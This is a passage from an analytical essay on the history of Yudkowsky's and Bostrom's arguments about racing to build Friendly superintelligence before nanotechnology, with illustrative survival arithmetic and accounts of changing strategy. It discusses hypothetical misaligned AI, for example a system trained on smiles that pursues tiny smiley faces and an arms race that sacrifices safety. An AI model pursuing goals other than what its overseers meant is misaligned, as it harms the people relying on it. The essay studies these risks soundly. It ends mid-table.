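His examples of progress suggest how he went wrong, because moving an atom is a very early step towards a factory that can make a jet. In the Plan he recalled that scientists had already spelled out "IBM" in xenon atoms and used mechanical force to make chemical bonds. These were real achievements, but the letters contained only 35 atoms. Freitas's minimal replicator would have about two million times as many, and it would have to assemble them without human help.

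The nanotechnology movement had warned about the mistake of expecting capabilities too soon. Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter of the book *Unbounding the Future*, told readers to expect claims that capabilities were "around the corner when they aren't". Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote in January 1999 that, although he was only 19, he would not ask for more time, because "Zyvex won't wait".

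Peterson and colleagues divided nanotechnology into four levels. Level 1 includes ordinary chemical synthesis, biotechnology and chip manufacturing. At Level 2, molecules assemble themselves into exact structures, or people move them mechanically. Level 3 consists of molecular machines that make other things, and Level 4 consists of factories that do this quickly and in bulk. Writing around 2017, two years after Drexler's date, they placed the catastrophic risks at Level 4, which they considered decades away.

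By 2026, scientists could do impressive work at the first two levels. They could fold DNA into chosen shapes and position atoms on a surface with fine probes. In 2022, Zyvex Labs, a successor to the company that had worried Yudkowsky, began taking orders for a machine that draws patterns on silicon by removing hydrogen atoms. These techniques are useful for research and for making some electronic devices. None is a general assembler, which would have to build many kinds of product, including the parts for another assembler.

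### Was protein folding enough?

One claim from 2001 was that solving protein folding would be enough to produce nanotechnology. It had some basis in Drexler's original proposal, which started with proteins designed as machine parts. If an AI could work out which chain of amino acids would fold into any desired part, it might design the first generation of molecular machines. A laboratory could then make the proteins, and the resulting machines could build better ones.

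AI has since solved much of the prediction problem. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. AI also made it much easier to design new proteins, because researchers could use it to propose a shape and then find a chain likely to fold into it. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for structure prediction.

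But predicting a protein's final shape doesn't explain how it folds, moves or speeds up a reaction. Even with a catalogue of parts, an engineer still has to make them move in the right order, supply them with power, correct errors and get them to build something useful. Proteins are also soft and mostly work in water, while Drexler's later designs were for stiff machines that work without it. Engineers would need several intermediate kinds of machine to get from one to the other.

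Six years after AlphaFold 2, no one had built an assembler, so solving structure prediction was clearly not enough for human researchers using the AI of the time. Brown would have expected this, since he thought the hard part was designing a whole system with a vast number of components. Someone could still argue that a superintelligence would solve the remaining problems quickly, but then most of the work would depend on the superintelligence, and protein folding would be only one of its tools.

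### What a missed date shows

The missed dates show that people had more time than Yudkowsky thought. Anyone who accepted a greater risk of hostile AI in order to build AI by 2005 would have been trying to escape a danger that still did not exist in 2025.

The years since 2000 do not show that nanowar would be survivable. Nobody has ever had the weapons, so Gubrud's claim about rivals who possess them has not been tested. In the Cold War, by contrast, two countries had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other and did not use them. The delay in developing nanotechnology does not prove Smalley right either, because a machine can be possible and still take much longer to build than its supporters expect.

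Some of the danger may also come from other technologies. Peterson and colleagues described biotechnology as a narrower kind of molecular machinery that will cause problems sooner. A small laboratory making a dangerous germ would be hard to detect for the same reasons as one making nanoweapons. Learning to stop people from making such germs would leave the world better prepared to stop nanoweapons.

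People have much less reason to hurry when a danger has no known date, though they still have a reason to act. Yudkowsky had put a 65 per cent chance on nanotechnology arriving in the eight years from 2007 to 2015, or about 8 per cent a year. If he was right, spending two more years making an AI safe would have added about 16 percentage points to the chance that nanotechnology came first. If nanotechnology is equally likely to arrive in any year of the next century, two extra years add only 2 points.

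## Which should come first, superintelligence or nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky also had a reason for wanting superintelligence first that applied whether the two technologies arrived in 2010 or 2110. He argued that a superintelligence that turned out well could help people survive nanotechnology, but nanotechnology that turned out well would do little to help them build a safe superintelligence. Bostrom made the same argument, which lasted longer than the forecasts made in 2000.

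### Three versions of the argument

Yudkowsky put this argument to Leitl in a single sentence in April 2001. About six weeks later, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky added that he thought AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but that this was irrelevant to which should come first. He argued that the order should depend on how much success with each technology reduces the danger from the other. Someone can therefore believe that AI is the more dangerous of the two and still want to face it first.

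He described two ways a Friendly AI might help. A Sysop would remove the problem altogether. Without one, Friendly AIs of roughly human ability could work as researchers, advisers and decision-makers. They would gladly develop defences against nanotechnological weapons but refuse to develop the weapons, so the defences would advance faster.

In his email to Leitl, Yudkowsky also asked Bostrom whether his paper on existential risks was out yet. Bostrom had presented an early version at the Foresight gathering that month. In the published version, *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly die out, putting deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a shield against it, so there would probably be a period when people had the weapon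 but no defence.

Bostrom doubted that a ban could prevent this. An imperfect ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough, because a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach of a ban on replicators could kill everyone. He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies advance, and therefore over the order they arrive in. He proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, for example, this would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

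He wanted to speed up superintelligence, despite its dangers, because it could reduce many other risks. It could advise on policy, and it would develop nanotechnology much faster than people could, which would shorten the time between the first replicators and a working shield. If each year without a shield carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 30 per cent over the seven years people might need to build one, compared with about 2 per cent over the five months a superintelligence might need.

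Bostrom allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so someone who thinks the first superintelligence should be an uploaded human might want nanotechnology first.

A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom left out the exception and relied more on the argument that, if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to face that risk anyway. If they build superintelligence first and it goes well, they may avoid the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, they face both risks. He concluded that the total risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

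The last four words of that conclusion go beyond what the argument supports. The argument is a reason to prefer one order, but a team that hurries to achieve that order may have to take less care.

### How much haste the order is worth

Let *a* be the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe if it comes first, and *n′* the risk that remains from nanotechnology once people have a Friendly superintelligence. Let *n* be the risk from nanotechnology if it comes first, and *a′* the risk from AI once people have mastered nanotechnology. The chance of surviving both is then

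AI first: (1 − *a*) × (1 − *n′*)

Nanotechnology first: (1 − *n*) × (1 − *a′*)

Nobody has measured these risks, but suppose that *a*, *n* and *a′* are each 30 per cent, and that a Friendly superintelligence reduces the risk from nanotechnology to 2 per cent. The chance of survival is then 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6 per cent if AI comes first, and 0.70 × 0.70 = 49 per cent if nanotechnology does.

If AI is equally dangerous whenever people build it, its risk does not affect which order is safer. Even if that risk is 90 per cent, the chance of survival is higher with AI first (9.8 per cent) than with nanotechnology first (7 per cent). Yudkowsky could therefore say that the relative safety of the two technologies was irrelevant.

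Suppose that the AI's builders can finish first only by racing, and that racing raises the AI risk from 30 to 50 per cent. The chance of survival with AI first then falls to 0.50 × 0.98 = 49 per cent, the same as with nanotechnology first, so racing cancels the benefit of building AI first.

A less reckless race may not improve the chance of survival either, because a team can't choose which technology comes first, only improve its own odds. Suppose racing raises the AI risk from 30 to 40 per cent, and that if nanotechnology comes first, people build AI afterwards at the old risk. The chance of survival is then 58.8 per cent if the racing team comes first, 9.8 percentage points higher than if nanotechnology does. If a careful team comes first, the gain is 19.6 points, twice as much. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if it more than doubles the team's chance of coming first, which is impossible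 if a careful team's chance is already better than even.

In 2000 Yudkowsky thought a slow AI project would almost certainly lose to nanotechnology, so racing could make sense to him. By 2026, AI was so far ahead of nanotechnology that even a careful project would very probably come first. The argument that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology therefore no longer gives a reason to hurry, even to someone who fully accepts it.

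### What a superintelligence could prevent

The 2 per cent in the example assumes a superintelligence powerful enough to stop anyone from using nanotechnology as a weapon. A Sysop would have that power, but the Friendly AIs of human ability that Yudkowsky described would not. He imagined one of them telling an employer who wanted something harmful to "go buy a tool-level AI, because I refuse to be part of this". An employer who wanted weapons could therefore buy a tool-level AI to help make them.

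If such AIs reduce the nanotechnology risk only to 20 per cent, AI first is still better when the AI risk is 30 per cent in both orders, since the chance of surviving both is 0.70 × 0.80, or 56 per cent. But if building AI early makes it even ten points riskier, AI first is better only if the remaining nanotechnology risk is below about 18 per cent.

AI could also make nanotechnology more dangerous, as Gubrud feared it would for rival armies. Bostrom hoped that superintelligence would bring the shield sooner through faster progress, but if several countries have superintelligences, that progress would also speed up the weapons. His argument works best if one Friendly superintelligence, or a group that cooperates, is far enough ahead to build the shield before anyone else can build the replicators.

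Bostrom warned in 2003 that the makers of a superintelligence might design it to serve only themselves. Such a system might be powerful enough to prevent every nanowar and still be a disaster for everyone else, so any assessment of the AI risk has to consider the builders' motives as well as their mistakes.

### Nanocomputers

AI and nanotechnology would each probably lead to the other soon afterwards, although the comparison treats them as separate. A superintelligence could develop nanotechnology, and nanotechnology could produce enormously powerful computers. In a footnote to *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI of roughly human ability running on a nanocomputer would be a superintelligence. He then set the point aside because he was discussing a world in which AIs lived as ordinary citizens.

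The point Bostrom set aside strengthens his case. If nanotechnology comes first, people may use the computers it makes possible to produce an AI by brute force, with little understanding of the AI's goals. If this raised the later AI risk from 30 to 50 per cent, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first would fall from 49 to 35 per cent. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), he listed better computing hardware, which would speed up AI progress, as one of three existential risks from nanotechnology. He was more worried about the other two, arms races and deliberately released grey goo. He thought faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase the total risk.

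However, the link with computing causes trouble for people who want to hurry AI, since faster computers are an obvious way to do it. In 2001 Yudkowsky opposed slowing computers relative to other technologies because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. But he also argued that faster computers make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier. Faster computers therefore make AI more likely to arrive first, but also more dangerous.

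Yudkowsky (2006) later repeated in his draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that Friendly AI should come before nanotechnology, but he counted anything that increases computing power as a net harm. Bostrom similarly argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people probably shouldn't celebrate advances in hardware, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book.

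Uploading is a reason to favour developing nanotechnology first, since it might make the first superintelligence safer. With the original numbers, nanotechnology first is better only if uploading reduces the later AI risk below 2 per cent, which would be hard to achieve. But if an AI built first would carry a 50 per cent risk, uploading only has to reduce the later risk below 30 per cent. The exception Bostrom made in 2002 therefore matters most to people who expect programmers to fail at Friendliness.

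According to the reading group's summary, promoting brain emulation, or uploading, looks better to people who worry less about "neuromorphic" AI and about a second transition. Neuromorphic AI copies some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person, so research meant to produce uploads might produce a strange new mind instead. The second transition is from uploads to AI. Uploads might later build an AI, and people would then face the risk they had hoped to avoid.

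### Whether anyone has to build a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both assumed that people would eventually face the risk from AI. If people can avoid that risk permanently, developing nanotechnology first would expose them to only one of the two dangers.

Let *q* be the chance that someone builds a superintelligence after people have survived nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of survival becomes (1 − *n*) × (1 − *qa′*). In the table, the nanotechnology risk is still 30 per cent, or 2 per cent with a Friendly superintelligence, and the risk from AI is the same whether it comes early or late.

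| AI risk, early or late | Survival with AI first | Survival with nanotechnology first, if AI is certain to follow | AI first is better if the chance that AI follows is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68.6% | 49% | 7% |
| 60% | 39.2% | 28% | 73% |
| 90% | 9.8% | 7% | 96% |

The more dangerous AI is, the more the case for building superintelligence before nanotechnology depends on superintelligence being inevitable. At an AI risk of 30 per cent, inevitability hardly matters, but at 90 per cent, building superintelligence first makes sense only if one is almost sure that nobody can prevent it.

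Bostrom made that claim because he thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if it did not require rare materials or large manufacturing plants. AI looked like that kind of technology in 2002. The leading AIs of the 2020s had enormous commercial value, but companies needed large data centres of specialised chips to train them, so a long delay is more plausible than Bostrom's reasoning suggests. A permanent ban is less plausible than a delay, because cheaper chips and better methods could eventually make those data centres unnecessary.

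### Local and majoritarian strategies

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky explained why he wanted to influence the order by speeding up a good technology. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task.

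Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology was unworkable because it would require everyone's cooperation. Slowing one down would require a majority, while a small group could speed one up. He thought strategies that needed a majority could work if people had decades, but warned that history books mostly leave out the movements that achieved nothing. He told people not to bother with such a movement unless they would devote their whole lives to it, and added that even one life would not be enough. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

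This is good advice for a small group that wants to make some difference. But rivals who don't care about Friendliness can use the same local strategy. With enough money, they can also speed up AI without asking anyone, and they can build on whatever the careful team publishes. The careful team may therefore make AI arrive sooner without being the one that builds it.

Work on Friendliness is also a local strategy, and it doesn't have to bring AI forward. In the original example, reducing the AI risk from 30 per cent to 20 per cent raises the chance of survival with AI first from 68.6 per cent to 78.4 per cent. Bostrom made a related point to Open Philanthropy in 2015. He imagined adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development. Because the safety field was so much smaller, its capacity would grow enormously, while that of AI development would grow only moderately.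 He expected the overall effect to be clearly good, even if faster AI development was bad by itself.

Advancing safety research ahead of AI capabilities applies differential technological development within AI. It avoids most of the dispute over whether superintelligence or nanotechnology should come first, since people can support safety research whether they expect nanotechnology in five years or never.

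### Whether waiting makes AI safer

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom returned to the argument about which technology should come first. He wrote that there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it was the riskiest technology. But he now pointed out that this assumes it is equally risky whenever people build it. If the risk falls with time, waiting may be better, even though it leaves more time for other disasters.

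The book and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* both distinguish *state risks* from *step risks*. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, such as living with nuclear weapons, where each extra year adds some chance of war. A step risk comes from making a particular change, such as the transition to superintelligence. Moving quickly reduces the total state risk, while preparation can reduce the step risk.

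Bostrom later cited a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to build a superintelligence is when the proportional rate of improvement in safety has fallen to the rate of background risk. The table shows the chance of surviving both the wait and the AI if the AI risk starts at 30 per cent and research reduces it by a tenth of its current value each year.

| Years of waiting | AI risk at the end | Survival with 1% background risk a year | Survival with 5% background risk a year |
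|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 18% | 78% | 64% |
| 12 | 8.5% | 81% | 49% |
| 25 | 2.2% | 76% | 27% |

With a background risk of 1 per cent a year, waiting about twelve years to build a superintelligence gives the best chance of survival. With 5 per cent, any wait makes survival less likely. Yudkowsky's forecast in 2000 implied a background risk of roughly 8 per cent a year from 2007. Anyone who believed that should have wanted a superintelligence at once, unless safety research was advancing very quickly. They should want to wait once they learn that nanotechnology is probably decades away, unless another danger has taken its place.

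If Yudkowsky was right that better computers make AI more dangerous each year, waiting increases both kinds of risk. But he was writing in 2001, when hardly anyone was working on AI safety, and even a small research field could have made faster progress. Better hardware and better safety research have opposite effects on the risk, and the argument about order does not establish which effect is stronger.

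Models of this kind are very sensitive to their inputs. *Differential technological development* reports that, on a simple reading of some survey results, faster progress in AI could easily reduce the world's exposure to the most extreme risks, but that different estimates of a few very uncertain quantities could reverse this conclusion. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk, because safer designs may persuade such people to build sooner and so cancel the gain in safety.

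### Where the argument stood in 2026

Yudkowsky no longer recommends building superintelligence first. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI, the computers that support it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. If so, Yudkowsky still wants to choose the order in which technologies arrive, but he now puts human enhancement first and has abandoned his old belief that delay cannot help.

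Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, argued that the plan to build a Friendly AI first was a bad idea even given what people knew at the time. He was writing mainly about MIRI's plan of around 2013, but he had objected to the Institute's approach since 2004. He thought a small team that had to work quickly and secretly could easily miss hidden problems. Cryptographers have published proofs that their systems were secure, invited the whole field to look for flaws, and still learned years later that an assumption was wrong. A secret project would have far fewer people checking its work on a much harder problem.

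One commenter replied that nobody should build such an AI, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Dai answered that people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless. A team that underestimates the risk from its own AI and exaggerates the risk from everyone else's will think going first is better than it is.

Dai preferred to delay AI and produce more geniuses, for example through embryo selection. Another commenter objected that geniuses had so far done more to advance dangerous AI than to make it safe, and that having more of them might speed up both kinds of work and lead to the same outcome sooner.

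Bostrom restates part of the argument in his 2026 paper, which claims that a superintelligence could reduce many other risks, including war and new biological weapons. But he now assumes that safety work can reduce the AI risk while people wait. He also considers that AI might increase the other dangers before it becomes a superintelligence, for example by helping more people make biological weapons.

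*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is mostly about whether existing people would live longer, not about humanity's chance of survival. In a note above an online version, Bostrom explained that he had planned to analyse humanity's chance of survival too, but had left it for future work that might never get done. Replying to critics in a discussion of the paper, he said he would not argue that considering only existing people was the correct moral view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless read the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he called abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom has thus neither withdrawn his old argument about which technology should come first nor defended it again in full.

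### A satire of the arithmetic

A recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum presents the race against nanotechnology as an investment opportunity. The post is a satire. Its author starts with Yudkowsky's forecasts and Bostrom's argument of 2002, and then supposes that preventing extinction would save 10^52 future lives. Even a 1 in 10^40 chance of doing so is worth

10^52 × 10^−40 = 10^12 lives,

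or a trillion. At $3,000 a life, a charity evaluator's estimate of what it costs to save someone today, donors should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion on building Friendly AI before the nanobots arrive.

The author then asks for $1 million a year for ten or twenty years, claiming at least a 1 in 10^48 chance of success. The joke's arithmetic is correct. That chance would save an expected 10,000 lives, so the project would cost between $1,000 and $2,000 a life, which is less than the charity.

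The satire applies to anyone who multiplies a tiny, invented probability by an enormous number of lives and treats the result as a reason to act. The same method can just as easily justify the opposite action. If there is a 1 in 10^40 chance that hurrying would *cause* extinction, donors should pay $3 quadrillion to prevent the project. The arithmetic provides no way to choose between these conclusions, because nobody has evidence about probabilities that small.

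The number of future lives doesn't affect whether AI or nanotechnology should come first. Each order's chance of survival is multiplied by the same value, so the better order is the same whether the future holds ten billion lives or 10^52. The argument also relies on risks of tens of per cent, not tiny probabilities such as 1 in 10^40. Its weakness is that those risks are guesses, and assuming that more time would make AI ten or twenty percentage points safer can be enough to reverse the answer.

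## Does haste leave time to make the AI safe?

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly superintelligence soon, and he thought speed and Friendliness hardly conflicted. By the end of 2002 he no longer believed he knew enough to start building one, because he had come to see Friendliness as a much harder problem. Nanotechnology had little to do with this change.

### A tenth of the work

Yudkowsky saw little conflict between haste and safety because he expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. A careful team would therefore take at most about 10 per cent longer than an equally good careless one. He expected differences in money and talent between projects to matter far more.

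The table shows how much depends on this estimate, for a project that would take ten years without any work on Friendliness.

| Work on Friendliness, compared with the rest of the AI | Time the careful team needs | How much faster it must work to tie with a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 years | 1.1 times |
| Half | 15 years | 1.5 times |
| The same | 20 years | 2 times |
| Three times as much | 40 years | 4 times |

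Yudkowsky's estimate included the hours needed to write a Friendly architecture and teach the AI, but not the years it might take to work out what to write. He acknowledged that Friendly AI might require great depth of understanding, even compared with building an AI. He presented the estimate as a prediction of his own theory, so anyone who doubted the theory had no reason to accept the estimate.

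### Why he thought delay made things worse

In March 2001 a single chip could do about a billion operations a second, and chips were doubling in power every couple of years. Yudkowsky thought the total power of the world's networked computers was doubling at least every nine months. At those rates, a chip would be 32 times as powerful after ten years, and the network about 10,000 times as powerful.

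Yudkowsky thought this growth would make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier. He listed five things that would affect how safe the AI was.

| What matters | Effect of faster computers, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|
| Intelligence needed to create an AI | Falls |
| Intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness | Stays the same |
| Intelligence needed to apply the theory | He did not say |
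| Intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary | He did not say |
| How much researchers' intelligence affects progress, compared with money and luck | He did not say |

Suppose that working out how to make an AI Friendly takes an ability of 100 on some scale, and that building an AI takes 120 today but two points less each year. For the next ten years, anyone who can build an AI can also work out how to make it Friendly. After that, some people will be able to build one but not make it Friendly. If the best researchers are at 110, they can build their AI in five years and will have more than enough ability to make it Friendly. This is why Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI soon after computers made any AI possible. He also thought public misinformation about AI had a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time.

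But if the best researchers are at 90, they can build an AI after fifteen years and can never make it Friendly. Yudkowsky could only say that "hopefully" the world was more like the first example.

The argument also makes Friendliness depend on ability and omits the time needed to develop the theory. Someone has to invent the theory only once, and then others can learn it. Yudkowsky wrote, correctly, that delaying research on Friendliness would not make Friendliness easier, but delaying the *AI* while that research continues could help a great deal if the theory takes decades.

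Even in 2001, he expected a race to leave less time for one safety measure, a controlled ascent, in which the AI waits while its programmers check its Friendliness. The wait had to be short compared with the project's lead over its competitors. A team with a three-month lead might be able to spend a few weeks on the check.

His estimate of one tenth did not cover a world with so much computing power that programmers could evolve an AI instead of designing one. The AI companies of the 2020s are closer to this exception than to his main prediction, because their programmers don't write out an AI's goals or reasoning. They train a very large network by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, which is different from evolving it, and then have to find out what it has learned.

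### How he changed his mind

In September 2008 Yudkowsky described his mistake in a series of blog posts. One of them, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, traces his first doubt to 2000. He still believed then that a superintelligence would discover what was right, if anything was, but it occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if nothing was right or wrong.

Yudkowsky could have answered that in such a world nobody would be obliged to respect their wishes. But these people would then have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected those wishes. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute and would presumably want to live. Yudkowsky didn't want a donor to regret helping him, so he began to work out what goals to give an AI in case it found none for itself.

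Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI began as a contingency plan. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, this let him admit a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and then 20 per cent, without rethinking the whole plan. He gave up the open-source project, but the Institute still meant to start programming as soon as it had enough money. He had formed this strategy when he thought progress towards superintelligence carried no danger. When he dropped that assumption, he repaired his arguments for the strategy and kept to it.

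Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated the real break to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he credited this to having come to see a mind as a physical process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Such a process can be very good at steering and still steer towards something terrible, so intelligence alone is no reason to expect a good result.

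He decided that he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet." He found this hard partly because AI researchers gave people credit for writing code, or at least for being ready to write it. He also saw that comparing himself to his rivals was a mistake, because even the best project can still fail if the problem requires more knowledge than any project has.

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* applies this to the race against nanotechnology. Yudkowsky recalled that he had not wanted to slow down when nanoweapons might arrive before superintelligence. He had since come to think that having an urgent reason to build something does not help make it work.

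The danger of haste doesn't show that stopping is safer. Yudkowsky wrote that only refusing to proceed until he knew positively that the ground was safe could have saved him. In 2001 he had criticised opponents of AI for this attitude, because people who refuse every risk may end up taking a larger one. His new rule makes sense if a hurried AI is almost certain to kill everyone, or if there is time to learn more. By 2002 he believed the first and had less reason to doubt the second.

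He wrote these posts about six years after the events, and warned in one that he did not trust his reconstruction of his old argument. A statement from December 2002, which a reader quoted in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, suggests a less complete break. In it, Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence and would offer his ideas to anyone who provided at least $100 million a year. He said he worked on AI because humanity was not giving enhancement enough attention to support it, and because computers kept getting faster.

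### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about the difficulty of Friendly AI in his next theory. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divided it into three problems. Programmers had to make an AI keep a goal while it rewrote itself, which he thought was relatively straightforward in theory. They had to choose something nice for it to do. They also had to specify the goal so that pursuing it wouldn't automatically wipe out the human species, which he called "the hard part". For example, an AI that had learned to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

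The new proposal was about what to choose. Under the 2001 definition, a Friendly AI would try to fulfil people's requests. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky used the term *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

He wanted the AI to predict what humankind as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where these predicted wishes agreed. For example, if Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but wishes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI would give more weight to what Fred would want if he hated nobody.

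Yudkowsky named three things that would make predictions of a person's wishes less reliable. *Spread* means the prediction could turn out in many ways. *Muddle* means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

The AI would need much more agreement to push humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one. If people's distant, wiser selves would probably care about cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have. If the predictions became too chaotic, a young AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

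Coherent extrapolated volition addresses a weakness in the earlier theory, because programmers no longer have to write down the right values. But they still have to decide how the AI should predict people's wishes and combine them, and different methods could give very different results. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises another objection, that human values may not converge however long people think. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost at once, because he had confused a way of starting an AI with a description of a nice place to live.

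He said that writing such an AI as an ordinary computer program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". He meant that programmers would need an AI able to learn what people want, not that the task was impossible. He thought destroying humanity was much easier, because someone could combine a few techniques that worked, without understanding why, into an AI that improved itself. Faster computers would make that easier without helping to make the AI Friendly.

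In 2001 Yudkowsky had used a similar point about computers to argue for hurrying. By 2004 he had stopped saying that Friendliness needed only a tenth of the work, and he saw the same point as a reason to fear that the careful team would lose. He still hoped to finish before anyone else built a self-improving AI, but the deadline now came from careless AI projects rather than nanotechnology.

### A mistake that training might not reveal

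In June 2006 Hibbard said that Yudkowsky had surely not rejected everything in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of mathematics. The estimate of one tenth therefore no longer had any support.

They were arguing about whether an AI could learn from examples what makes people happy. Yudkowsky imagined training one on 15 examples. Three are human smiles, labelled good, and twelve are dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled bad. The AI later becomes a superintelligence and meets things it has never seen, including tiny smiley faces. The 15 examples fit both a rule that counts only human smiles as good and a rule that also counts smiley faces, so the AI's makers can't tell from them which rule it has learned.

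Hibbard thought it was absurd to suppose that an AI could be clever enough to rule the world and still mistake a smiley face for a person. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people about such things would learn to agree with them. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would know the difference, but that this knowledge wouldn't determine which of the two it counted as good.

The AIs of the 2020s support part of Hibbard's case, since they learned to classify pictures much as people do. But Yudkowsky's objection still stands, because an AI can understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else. More examples of the same kind may not reveal the mistake, so even a team in a hurry has to understand what the AI has learned, or test it in situations like those it will meet when it is powerful, and both take time.

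### What the Institute said it was for

The Singularity Institute's descriptions of its own purpose changed along with Yudkowsky's views.

| Year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000 | To create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2001 | To support Friendly AI so that it arrives sooner, both in absolute terms and relative to other technologies |
| 2007 | To make sure that whatever smarter-than-human AI people eventually build is friendly |
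| 2010 | To reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion |

The statement for 2007 is a journalist's summary, from Bailey's report on that year's Singularity Summit. The last statement is from *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), which does not discuss nanotechnology or making AI arrive sooner. It warns of an AI arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

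The Institute now proposed to start research programmes for others to continue. Computer scientists could study programs that rewrite themselves without changing their goals, and neuroscientists could study whether copying the brains of people with known motives would be safer. Others could look for ways to help countries cooperate. Yudkowsky and colleagues still thought a treaty restricting AI would be difficult to enforce, because AI offered such large benefits.

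The Institute had not completely given up on building Friendly AI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem by itself, "so our mission: just go do it". He meant finding and funding people to work through the theoretical problems. The Institute had stopped trying to speed up the Singularity long before it gave up hope of bringing it about safely.

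### The cost of a day's delay

The oldest argument for hurrying was about everyday deaths rather than war. In "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky wrote that he had had enough of a planet on which 150,000 people died every day. If a superintelligence could end disease and ageing, each day's delay would mean about that many deaths. Max More made a similar argument against relinquishment.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom started with a much larger cost of delay. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which he took to contain about 10^13 stars. A civilisation with advanced technology might get 10^42 computer operations a second from the energy of each star. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, the number of people who could be alive at once is

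10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

If each person lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Bostrom's more cautious estimate, which assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star and no simulated people, is still about 10^14 lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, despite the large losses from delay. The stars will last for billions of years, and extinction would lose all of that time, while a delay loses only the length of the delay. Suppose people could use the supercluster for a billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion years.

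The number of people alive at once doesn't affect how a delay compares with a change in risk. With 10^38 people alive at once, a billion years would hold 10^45 lives, so raising the chance of that future by one percentage point adds 10^43 expected lives. A ten-year delay loses 10^37, a millionth as many. Both figures are smaller on the cautious estimate, but the ratio is the same.

The table compares this with an argument that counts only people now alive. It assumes a population of six billion, about that of 2000, and a superintelligence that would prevent every death as soon as it arrived.

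| Delay | Deaths during the delay | Cut in extinction risk needed, counting only the living | Cut needed, counting a billion years of future people |
|---|---|---|---|
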